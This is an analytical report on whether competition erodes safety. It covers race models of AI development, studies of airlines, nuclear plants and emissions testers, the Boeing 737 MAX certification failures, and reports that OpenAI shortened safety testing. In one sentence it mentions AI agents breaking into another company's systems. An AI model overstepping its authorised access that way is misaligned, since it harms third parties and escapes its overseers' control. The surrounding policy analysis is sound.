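In the prisoner's dilemma, skipping the test earns a company $1 million more than running it, whatever its rival does. So both companies skip it and earn $1 million each, although they would have earned $3 million each if both had tested.

The assurance game, also called the Stag Hunt, differs in one payoff. A company that skips the test while its rival tests earns only $2 million, perhaps because shops prefer to stock the tested heater. Each company now does best by doing what its rival does, so both companies may keep testing or both may keep skipping.

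Suppose a company believes its rival will test with probability p. In the assurance game, its expected profit is 3p if it tests and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, if it skips testing. Testing is the better choice if p is above one half. An inspector whom both companies believe could therefore get both to test by telling each that the other is testing.

In the prisoner's dilemma, testing still has an expected profit of 3p, but skipping has an expected profit of 4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 3p. Skipping is therefore always worth $1 million more, even if a company is certain that its rival is testing. To make testing the better choice, somebody has to change the payoffs, for example by fining a company more than $1 million for selling an untested heater. Inspection is still useful, but only for catching offenders.

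Repeated dealings can change the payoffs too. Suppose both companies launch a heater every year, and each tests its heaters until it catches the other skipping tests, then never tests again. A company that skips gains $1 million this year and loses $2 million in every later year, so skipping is worthwhile only if the company cares little about the future. The threat of retaliation deters skipping only if the rival would find out. Askell and colleagues note that a repeated prisoner's dilemma can come to resemble an assurance game in this way, but that very rapid progress in AI would make the situation more like a single round, which gives companies less reason to cooperate.

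Askell and colleagues list five things that favour cooperation:

- more trust that others will cooperate
- a larger gain when everyone does
- a smaller loss for a company that cooperates alone
- a smaller gain from exploiting a careful rival
- a larger loss when nobody takes care

Regulation, liability law and customers can directly affect all but the first. Askell and colleagues think this is the most plausible reason why drug companies, which also gain from launching early, do not race to the bottom on safety. They stress that their argument assumes at least a moderate advantage from being first. In some markets, later entrants do better because they can learn from the first company's research and mistakes, so companies have less reason to hurry.

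### A model of an AI race

The heater table treats care as a yes-or-no choice and ignores differences in skill. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that differ in skill and can choose how much care to take as they race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

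A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 0, a team does not mind who wins and has no reason to hurry. When e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The maximum μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When μ is 1, a team that drops all its precautions can make up for the largest possible gap in skill. When μ is 6, it can make up for only a sixth of that gap.

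Suppose there are n teams and none knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team was going to win anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Adding teams lowers s because each team is less likely to win anyway, and so has less to lose by taking a risk.

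Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. At an enmity of 0.5, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 6, two teams | μ = 6, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 2% | 0.5% |
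| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 8% | 19% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

Teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. When they know everybody's capability, the leader bases its safety level on its lead over the second team. With an enmity of 0.5, a leader that is 0.25 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.5, however capable both teams are. Knowing everybody's capability is sometimes safer than knowing only one's own. This is the case when μ is 1, because a team that can see it is well ahead can take more precautions.

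This result concerns information about capability, so it is not an argument for secrecy in general. The inspector in the assurance game supplies information about precautions. An AI developer that publishes its benchmark scores shows rivals how close the race is. If it lets outsiders check its safety work, it may give rivals a reason to do the same.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering the risk by building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge. OpenAI promised something similar in 2018, saying that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it.

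The percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The model has a single winner, no regulator and no customers, and precautions always slow a team down. Askell and colleagues later considered a race with no finish line, in which companies keep competing to stay ahead. They concluded that companies would still have reason to hurry when the gap between them was small, but that a leader far in front would have less reason to trade safety for speed.

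### Airline profits and accidents

The United States began to deregulate its airlines in 1978, allowing them to compete on price. Critics feared that the airlines would save money on safety. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, reported that fatal accidents fell from an average of 6.3 a year before deregulation to 3.8 after. The average number of passengers killed each year fell from 168 to 122.

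This comparison cannot settle the matter because aircraft and air traffic control had been improving for decades, and accidents might have fallen even faster without deregulation. More careful studies have not found such an effect. The Cato Institute's author and the economist William Shughart examined deaths per mile flown on major airlines between 1964 and 1986 and found no harm from deregulation. *Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance* (Stamolampros, 2022) reports that a 1997 study by Adrangi and colleagues also found no significant effect. But accidents are so rare that such studies could miss a modest effect.

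Financial trouble seems to make some airlines less safe. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986. She compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin (profit as a share of sales) in the previous year, which reduced the risk of mistaking losses caused by an accident for its cause. She also controlled for the number and length of flights, the airline's experience, the share of international flights and the harsh conditions in Alaska.

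Rose found that less profitable airlines had more accidents, particularly among small and medium-sized airlines. Airlines in the sample averaged about 1.3 accidents a year, few of them fatal, so she counted non-fatal accidents as well. She found a similar pattern in less serious incidents, although those records are less reliable because careful airlines may report more of their incidents than careless ones.

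Rose wrote that her finding is not an argument for or against deregulation. To use it as one, we would need to know how deregulation affected profits and whether airlines had been spending too much or too little on safety beforehand.

Profits can also fall for reasons unrelated to rivals. Stamolampros found that American airlines had worse safety records when fuel prices, interest rates and stock-market volatility were higher. To find the cause, he used safety violations as a proxy for managers' decisions and online employee reviews as a proxy for staff mood, and concluded that managers' decisions were the more likely explanation. Higher fuel prices affect all airlines at once, so this is better evidence for harm from production pressure than for harm from competition.

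A study by Madsen of 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007 found a more complicated link between profit and safety. According to BYU, airlines were safest when their financial results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10% by which an airline's results differed from its profit goal, in either direction, an accident was 7% less likely. If a lack of money alone caused accidents, the airlines furthest below their goals should have been the most dangerous. Perhaps managers are most tempted to save on safety when a small saving would be enough to reach the target, as with the heater company's launch bonus. Madsen doubted that anyone did this consciously.

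### Nuclear plants sold into competitive markets

When American states opened their electricity markets to competition from the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of the nation's nuclear reactors to independent companies. The new owners had to sell their power at market prices, while the remaining utilities still charged regulated prices based on their costs. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared how safety changed at the sold plants and at the others. For example, if unsafe events had fallen from ten to six at the sold plants and from ten to eight at the others, Hausman would have attributed a reduction of two events to the sales.

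Safety did not get worse at the sold plants and may have improved. Compared with the other plants, they had fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and fewer of the unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction. Their workers also received less radiation. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. But the sold plants also produced considerably more electricity, which gave more opportunities for something to go wrong.

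Hausman suggests that the new owners had more to lose from a shutdown. An existing reactor is cheaper to run than a plant that burns fossil fuel, so its owner could earn large profits at market prices while it ran. If an accident closed the reactor for months, the owner lost those profits and also had to pay for repairs. Utilities that could recover their costs through regulated prices may have felt this loss less and so had less reason to improve maintenance.

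The same incentive works against safety when a precaution requires a shutdown, as at Davis-Besse, where the owner wanted to postpone an inspection. Hausman's measures would also be more likely to pick up a malfunction that changes a plant's output than acid slowly eating through a reactor lid. She acknowledges that nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, and that her measures are useful only if they rise and fall with that risk.

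Her explanation also depends on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant. Owners have limited liability for a catastrophic accident, so their own interest in safety is too weak from society's point of view. An owner that expects to close a plant soon may skip repairs, because it has few future profits to protect.

The study is better evidence about the profit motive than about a race, because a nuclear plant that skips maintenance does not win customers from other plants by being first, as a heater company can when it skips its test.

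### Vehicle inspectors and their rivals

Vehicle inspectors' customers would often prefer less strict inspections. New York requires cars to pass an emissions test, usually at a private garage, and fixes the price of the test. Since garages cannot compete by charging less, one way to attract customers is to pass cars that should fail. A driver who gets a pass is more likely to return, and may bring the garage repair work worth thousands of dollars a year.

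*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010, adjusting for each car's model, age and mileage, and for the neighbourhood. Each additional garage within 0.2 miles was associated with a pass rate about 0.09 percentage points higher. The average pass rate was 93%, so this difference equals about one in 80 of the cars that would otherwise fail.

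Several comparisons suggest that the effect of nearby rivals came from cheating rather than better repairs. Garages that tested only an organisation's own fleet, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby. Owners of luxury cars, who seldom switched garages, got no significant extra leniency. The effect was about 0.25 points per rival for cars built in 2000 or earlier and close to zero for newer ones. The rules made it easier for a mechanic to pass an older car by clearing the fault codes stored in its computer.

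New garages responded to nearby rivals more strongly than established ones did. Bennett and colleagues argue that a new garage could not attract drivers with a low introductory price, so leniency was one of the few ways to win them.

The effect in New York is small, and a study from Chile may explain why. Chile's government decides how many firms may inspect vehicles in each local market, and about half the markets had only one. In 13 markets, the government added competitors. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) followed the same vehicles and firms before and after such changes, using more than 15 million inspections of vehicles at least ten years old.

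When a competitor entered the market, a vehicle's chance of passing the overall inspection at an existing firm rose by nearly ten percentage points. The pass rate for the emissions part rose by about five points from 90%, so inspectors rejected half as many polluting vehicles. The change was largest where a monopoly ended, and further competitors added little. Barahona and colleagues also applied Bennett's method to Santiago, which already had several competitors, and found virtually no effect, although the city showed clear signs of cheating. Comparisons among markets that are already competitive may therefore miss most of the harm.

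Air pollution rose by about 20% in markets that gained a competitor, but Barahona and colleagues found no effect on road accidents. They suggest that drivers may learn of a mechanical fault during the inspection even if the car passes, and then repair it or drive more carefully. Drivers have more reason to fix bad brakes than to pay for cleaner exhaust, which mostly benefits other people.

The Chilean case also suggests that companies in an assurance game may not find the better outcome on their own. In Barahona and colleagues' model of a market with two firms, each does best by copying the other, so either both report honestly or both cheat. They share the same pool of vehicles either way, and cheating puts their licences at risk, so both should prefer honesty. In Chile, however, leniency increased as soon as competition arrived. It had already begun to rise at least two quarters earlier,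 apparently because existing firms wanted a reputation for easy passes before the newcomer opened.

Barahona and colleagues recommend giving each market to a single firm, chosen by open tender. Firms would still compete for the contract, but not for individual drivers. Service could get worse as a result, but the only service improvement they found when competitors entered was a 26% fall in inspection times. Part of that fall may have come from less careful work.

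### Why the results differ

The industries differ in whether customers reward safety, who bears the harm, and whether unsafe conduct costs the company money.

| | Nuclear plants | Airlines | Emissions testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What customers reward | Electricity, whatever the plant's safety | Safety, but they can seldom judge it | A pass |
| Who bears the harm | The owner in a minor failure, the public in a disaster | Mainly passengers and crew | People who breathe the air |
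| Cost of unsafe conduct to the company | Large if the plant has to close | Fairly small after a crash | Small unless a regulator notices |
| What researchers found | No decline in safety after the sales, perhaps some improvement | No clear harm from deregulation, but more accidents at less profitable airlines | More leniency when rivals are near |

The stock market alone gives airlines too little reason to be safe, because a crash costs society far more than it takes off the value of the airline's shares. Stamolampros cites a 1988 study by Borenstein and Zimmerman, which found that a crash reduced that value by about 1% on average, or $4.5 million. Later work found a loss of about 2.5% when the airline seemed to be at fault.

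Passengers know little about maintenance, so they cannot easily give airlines the missing incentive for safety. Savage observes that safety is arguably the most important quality of air travel, yet airlines rarely compete on it openly. He attributes this to market failures, which leave mainstream airlines offering much the same level of safety.

The power to punish also matters less if the regulator cannot detect the offence. New York's regulator carried out nearly 7,000 open and covert audits of garages in 2010, including at least one at every garage. It revoked 66 licences and suspended 109, but garages still passed cars that should have failed. Enforcement is also intensive in Chile, but Barahona and colleagues point out that cheating is harder to spot when every firm does it, because no firm's pass rate stands out. A nuclear regulator has fewer sites to watch and can station inspectors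 at them, although this was not enough at Davis-Besse.

With only three industries that differ in several ways, nobody can tell how much each condition contributes. But the results rule out the claim that more competition always reduces safety.

### Which conditions hold in AI development

Competition probably reduces everyday faults in AI models. Customers can see that a model writes faulty code or invents facts, and can switch to a rival's model, so developers have good reason to fix these problems.

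Customers cannot judge the severe risks that safety frameworks cover, such as whether a model would help somebody make a biological weapon. Askell and colleagues argue that even developers may find such risks extremely difficult to measure. Some customers may also prefer weaker safeguards. If a model refuses to answer a chemist's harmless question, the chemist may switch to a more permissive model, much as a driver looks for a lenient garage.

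Much of the harm would also fall on others, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In a catastrophe, the damage could exceed everything the developer owns, so even strict liability would make it pay for only part of the harm.

The incentive that seems to have helped at nuclear plants is weaker for AI developers. A developer loses money when its service goes down, so it has reason to prevent faults that cause an outage. But somebody could misuse a model for months while the service keeps running and bringing in revenue. A nuclear regulator could close a dangerous plant and cut off its income. The fines that California's Senate Bill 53 allows for violating a safety framework are a much smaller threat to a large company than closure.

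Experts do regard competition as a serious danger. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 AI experts in three rounds in late 2025. Competitive dynamics tied with dangerous capabilities as the most severe of 24 risks. On average, the experts estimated a 16.6% chance that competition would lead to catastrophic harm within five years if companies and governments took no further measures. Catastrophic harm here included financial losses above $100 billion as well as more than a million deaths.

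These figures are opinions, and the panel was pessimistic about most risks, giving 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. When Saeri and colleagues asked about a future with practical safety measures, only five risks remained above 10%, and competition was not one of them.

For catastrophic risks, AI development looks on balance more like emissions testing than nuclear power, because customers cannot see the danger and other people bear most of the harm. This is a judgement by analogy. A direct test, like the Chilean study, would compare developers' safety work before and after a rival arrived, but it would be hard to run because there are few frontier developers and they face much the same rivals.

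It is also unclear whether developers are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. Askell and colleagues believe that many AI companies would prefer a safer industry, but companies would prefer that in both games. The games differ in whether a company would still cut corners if it were certain that its rivals would not. A company's promise to slow down if others do is weak evidence of what it would do, because a company that intended to exploit its rivals' caution would have reason to make the same promise.

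## Boeing 737 MAX: certification by the company under pressure

An airline choosing between two aircraft can compare their fuel bills, but it relies largely on a regulator to judge their safety. Boeing developed the 737 MAX, a short-haul jet, to match a more fuel-efficient aircraft from its European rival Airbus. Two of the new jets crashed within five months, killing everyone on board.

The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation that collected about 600,000 pages of records from sources including Boeing, airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. Boeing's emails support many of the report's findings, though its judgements are harsher than Boeing's or the FAA's.

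### Matching Airbus

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its existing short-haul jet with new engines that were expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15%. The next month, the head of Boeing's airliner division told employees he did not expect Boeing to fit new engines to the 737, which dated from the 1960s. He preferred to build a new small aircraft by the end of the decade.

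That spring American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than ten years, warned Boeing that it was about to order hundreds of jets from Airbus. By August Boeing had launched a 737 with new engines. An industry analyst estimated this would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new aircraft.

Boeing's decision to put new engines on the old 737 design was not careless in itself, since Airbus had done the same with one of its own aircraft. But it let Boeing keep some old equipment. The 737 lacked a modern crew-alerting system, which helps pilots prioritize when several warnings sound at once. Such systems had been common on newly certified aircraft since 1982. The FAA accepted Boeing's argument that fitting one to the MAX would be impractical and too expensive.

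### Training as a design constraint

Airlines also wanted to avoid retraining their pilots. The FAA rates the training pilots need to move from one version of an aircraft to another on a scale from A to E. Level A requires only reading, and level B can be done on a computer. Boeing aimed for level B or lower, so that pilots of the previous 737 would not need simulator training.

In a December 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines, Boeing agreed to cut the price of each MAX by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders by early 2017 and options on another 191, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

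The training level is a proxy for how differently two aircraft handle. A manufacturer can earn a low level by making the aircraft more alike, by making the differences look smaller than they are, or by leaving out useful equipment that might require more training. In 2013 an engineer proposed a computed airspeed reading to check the aircraft's measured speed. Managers rejected it because of its cost and because it might have led to simulator training.

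Boeing announced in July 2014 that pilots would not need a simulator course, two years before the FAA provisionally agreed. The FAA estimated that the computer lessons would take about two hours. Boeing gave its technical pilots an award for helping to secure this result. Its chief technical pilot later talked at least one foreign airline out of using simulators, and boasted to a colleague about how much money he was saving the company.

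Managers also tracked the schedule with a countdown clock in a conference room, and the chief project engineer received restricted stock options after the first flight in 2016 for keeping to the timetable. The House committee found that Boeing had cut 2,000 hours from one kind of electronics testing to save money, but did not show that those hours would have exposed the fault that caused the crashes.

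### MCAS and its single sensor

The MAX's larger engines and their position affected its stability in some conditions, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Two sensors, one on each side of the fuselage, measure the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle becomes too steep, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. MCAS relied on only one of the two sensors. When that sensor's reading was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilot.

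As Barkett and colleagues recount, Boeing first designed MCAS as a minor system for rare situations. In March 2016 the programme's leaders approved a stronger version that also worked at low speed, because the aircraft had to behave acceptably near a stall to be certified. The maximum stabiliser movement per activation rose from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. If a pilot corrected the movement, MCAS could activate again.

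Engineers grade a possible failure by its likely effect, and the grade determines how much protection the system needs. Under FAA guidance, a single fault must not be able to cause a catastrophe. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that Boeing had graded an unwanted activation of MCAS as "major", two grades below catastrophic. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond in time.

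FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten, and described the result as "catastrophic". One slow response does not show how most pilots would perform, but it should have led to more tests, because an airline pilot who had never heard of MCAS could hardly be expected to do better than a test pilot. Boeing cited the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 but kept the four-second assumption.

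A second sensor could have made the aircraft less dependent on pilots reacting quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that a sensor gives a falsely high reading once in 100,000 flights. MCAS would activate wrongly about that often if it relied on one sensor, but only about once in 10 billion flights if it required two sensors to agree and they failed independently. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing kept the design. After strengthening MCAS in 2016, the company did not repeat its analysis of single and combined failures.

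Much of what Boeing's staff knew never reached the people at the FAA who needed it, according to the House committee.

| Date | What happened at Boeing | What the FAA knew |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot takes more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS | The committee found no evidence that Boeing told it |
| June 2013 | Staff agree to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an older system, to avoid extra certification and training | The committee found no evidence that it knew of the plan |
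| March 2016 | Managers approve a stronger MCAS | Its test pilots knew, but its training specialists and the office supervising Boeing did not |
| June 2016 | An engineer questions repeated activation after a test flight | Nobody passed on the concern |
| August 2017 | Boeing finds that a warning of disagreement between the two sensors does not work on most MAX aircraft | Boeing told it only after the first crash |

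Hours after managers approved the stronger version of MCAS, the chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know that MCAS had been made stronger. The committee could not establish whether the approval and the request were coordinated. The chief project engineer later said he had approved the redesign without knowing that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or how the 2012 test had gone.

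The 737 MAX case looks more like Vaughan's structural secrecy than the normalisation of deviance. Unlike NASA with its eroding O-rings, Boeing had no series of MCAS failures in service to get used to.

### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a newly fitted sensor on a Lion Air MAX in Indonesia gave false readings, and MCAS began to push the nose down. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit told the crew how to cut power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the stabiliser or the switches used to cut its power.

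The same aircraft took off from Jakarta the next morning as Flight 610, with a different crew. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counter it. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another false reading activated MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. All 157 people on board died, bringing the number killed in the two crashes to 346. A diver also died during the recovery work in Indonesia.

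The airlines may share some of the blame. A Lion Air mechanic supplied photographs as evidence of his work on the sensor, but investigators found they showed a different aircraft. A whistleblower accused Ethiopian Airlines of faulty repairs and inaccurate records. Even so, a safe design should tolerate one bad sensor. The crew of an earlier Lion Air flight survived partly because they had an extra pilot.

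Between the crashes, in December 2018, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX could have 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, killing more than 2,900 people. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Because the estimate covered decades, officials may have expected the fix to be ready before another crash. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so, and said it had previously lacked the data to justify a grounding.

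### Company employees acting for the FAA

The FAA has too few staff to check every part of a new airliner, and it has delegated some of the work for more than 50 years. Under a programme created in 2005, a manufacturer runs a unit of its own employees who decide on the FAA's behalf whether a design meets the rules. Boeing paid these employees, who were called authorised representatives at the time of the MAX, but they were supposed to represent the FAA.

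Delegation makes sense because a manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best, and regulators around the world use it. The FAA intended to keep the certification of new and high-risk features for itself. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks on the MAX to Boeing, or about a third. By November 2016 Boeing was responsible for 79 of 91, or 87%.

In a survey Boeing ran that month, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The MAX's two senior managers told the House committee that they knew of the survey but did not consider undue pressure a significant issue. The committee found four occasions in the MAX programme when representatives had not passed important information to the FAA. It acknowledged that not all of these omissions broke FAA rules, because the representatives often had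 no specific duty to report what they knew.

An engineer who had worked under both the old and new systems told the *Seattle Times* that under the old system, he would have lost his livelihood if he hadn't made the decisions the FAA would have made. He thought that check no longer existed.

The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour. On the MAX, they accepted a design in which fragments from a failing engine could cut the rudder cable, against the advice of many FAA specialists and a safety review panel. On the 787, a larger Boeing jet, they overruled specialists on lightning protection. A former FAA engineer testified that managers had also declined to support a proposal to enclose the 787's lithium batteries in steel. The FAA required a steel enclosure after battery fires led it to ground the aircraft in 2013.

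None of these disputes concerned MCAS. Most of the FAA's specialists lacked the information they would have needed to object to it. More independent managers might have settled the rudder-cable dispute differently, but they could not have overruled an MCAS decision they didn't know about.

### Boeing's and the FAA's accounts

Boeing and the FAA suggested that the MAX's certification had complied with the rules. The committee replied that if a compliant aircraft model could crash twice in five months, the rules were at fault. Both positions can be true, and together they suggest that compliance had become a poor proxy for safety. The FAA's acting head conceded in May 2019, though, that MCAS should have been classed as critical to safety.

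Boeing's lawyer disputed the committee's reading of the June 2013 meeting, writing that staff had only agreed to keep the name MCAS. The meeting record shows that staff would use the name internally but describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to the older system. Boeing blamed a supplier for the broken sensor warning, but it had tested the supplier's software in 2015 and missed the fault. Even after the Lion Air crash, Boeing maintained that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of the training manual were valid.

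In January 2021 Boeing settled a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the United States, agreeing to pay about $2.5 billion in penalties and compensation. It admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training specialists about MCAS. A jury acquitted the former chief technical pilot in 2022, after his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about changes to MCAS, so some doubt remains about who knew of them.

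### Reforms before the door-plug accident

The clearest changes were to the aircraft. When the FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, it required MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once per event. Pilots also had to train in a simulator, which Boeing had spent years trying to avoid.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems that can move an aircraft's controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must examine assumptions about how pilots will respond before it delegates decisions on critical features, and it approves the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf. The law also penalises supervisors who interfere with those employees. These rules closely address the failures over MCAS.

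Congress relaxed another part of the law under pressure. This part barred the FAA from certifying airliners without a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022. Two further versions of the MAX were not ready by then, and Congress lifted the deadline for them on condition that Boeing add other safety features across the MAX fleet. Boeing had a safety argument, since pilots might make mistakes when switching between versions with different alerts. But Congress already knew about the other versions when it set the deadline.

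The law also created an expert panel on safety culture, which reported in February 2024. It found a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and other employees. Boeing had reorganised the unit that acts for the FAA, which made interference harder, but managers could still retaliate through pay and the order of layoffs.

### The door plug

Before the panel reported, another MAX came close to disaster. On 5 January 2024, a door plug, which covers an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 about six minutes after it left Portland, Oregon. CBS News reported that eight of the 177 people on board had minor injuries. The four bolts that should have held the plug were missing, and any one of them could have prevented the accident. Workers at the factory had removed the plug and put it back without the bolts. Michigan Public (2025) reported that investigators never found out who did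 this.

The 2020 law could have done little to prevent this, because it mainly dealt with how the FAA approves designs. The plug's design included the bolts, and the failure happened in production. The House committee had already published a warning about production. In June 2018 a supervisor at the 737 factory told its general manager that schedule pressure was harming quality, and he later proposed stopping the line, as the military would. By his account, the manager replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation.

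The NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) blamed Boeing for failing to train, guide and supervise its factory workers adequately. The board also found that the FAA had not made Boeing fix "repetitive and systemic" problems in its records of parts removal, and that Boeing's safety management system was inadequate. In a 2015 settlement with the FAA over earlier lapses, Boeing had paid an initial $12 million and promised to set up such a system.

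The NTSB recommended redesigning the door plug, refitting aircraft already in service, and tracking removed parts, according to Flying's *NTSB Releases Final Report on Alaska Door Plug Failure*. The FAA said it had "fundamentally changed how it oversees Boeing" since the accident (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

The clearest change in oversight came in January 2024, when the FAA limited Boeing to building 38 MAX aircraft a month. Boeing now had to improve quality before it could exceed that rate, and the FAA did not raise the limit to 42 until October 2025. Quality problems and a strike also held back production, keeping it below 38 a month for much of 2024.

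Pressure on the representatives seems to have continued. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed a representative to sign off a MAX that the representative had judged did not meet the standards, so that the company could deliver it on time. The representative's judgment suggests that some were willing to resist. Later that month the FAA let Boeing resume issuing final safety certificates for some new aircraft, but only in alternate weeks. FAA inspectors would issue them in the other weeks.

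The criminal case had less visible effect. The Justice Department decided in May 2024 that Boeing had breached the 2021 settlement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty. A judge rejected the plea deal in December. Prosecutors then agreed to drop the charge in return for a further $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending, and the judge dismissed the case in November 2025.

Of the measures aimed at Boeing's conduct, the production limit and the FAA's own inspections are the most likely to have changed what happened in the factory. The fullest test of the design rules would be an aircraft developed entirely under the 2020 law.

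### Delegation and aviation's safety record

Aviation became very safe while the FAA was delegating heavily to manufacturers. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft. From 2010 to 2018 American airlines had one passenger death, although they flew more than ten million flights a year. If delegation regularly let dangerous designs through, we would expect more crashes.

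The safety record of American airlines is weaker evidence for certification than it looks. It counts only deaths on those airlines, so it leaves out both MAX crashes, even though the FAA had certified the aircraft. It also depends on pilots, maintenance and air traffic control, which can make up for a poor design when they are good. The House committee argued that the record had made Boeing and the FAA complacent, which is plausible but hard to test.

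The MAX case cannot show that delegation makes aircraft less safe than certification by government staff alone. The committee examined only Boeing's certification unit, so it could not say whether other manufacturers put the same pressure on their representatives. The case also cannot show how much the rivalry between Boeing and Airbus mattered. Airbus faced the same rivalry and also modified an old aircraft, while Boeing's 787, a new design, also had a certification failure.

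The evidence does support a narrower criticism of how Boeing and the FAA used delegation. Boeing had hundreds of millions of dollars at stake in the training decision and also controlled most of the information the FAA needed to make it. Barkett and colleagues see the same weakness in AI developers' assessments of their own models. Most of those developers have no equivalent of the FAA, which at least had the legal power to refuse a certificate.

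## Release speed, benchmark scores and user numbers at AI developers

AI developers largely decide for themselves when a model is safe enough to release. A developer might cut safety work to launch sooner or to raise its user ratings or public test scores. It might also do all the safety work it planned and still go wrong because it measured safety poorly. Critics often treat these as the same problem, but giving testers more time does little good if their tests measure the wrong thing.

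### Less time for testing

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. The report relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* recounts that OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months but gave testers only days with o3, a newer and more capable model. The newspaper's sources said OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who thought the company should be "more cautious, not less".

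A shorter testing period doesn't necessarily mean less thorough testing. The US Food and Drug Administration reviewed drugs faster after 1992 partly because it hired more reviewers, and OpenAI similarly said that automated tests had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The unnamed testers said that testing had also become less thorough. That is the more serious charge, but outsiders can't check it without knowing which tests OpenAI ran on each model.

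OpenAI had committed to fine-tuning its models, which means training them further on specialist data, to test how much they could help someone make a biological weapon. The *Financial Times* reported that it had run these tests only on older, less capable models. This claim can be checked against OpenAI's safety report on a model called o3-mini, which gives a fine-tuning result only for the older GPT-4o. The company replied that no standard requires fine-tuning and that it documents its methods openly.

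OpenAI also tested "checkpoints", which are unfinished versions of a model, instead of the version it released. A former technical employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. A small late change can matter, as Boeing found when it strengthened MCAS without repeating its failure analysis, but nobody has shown that one mattered in OpenAI's case.

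When Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, asked OpenAI about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework. A former employee told the newsletter, "I could never really tell what we had promised". This is one person's recollection, but if other staff were also unsure, they could have broken a promise without noticing.

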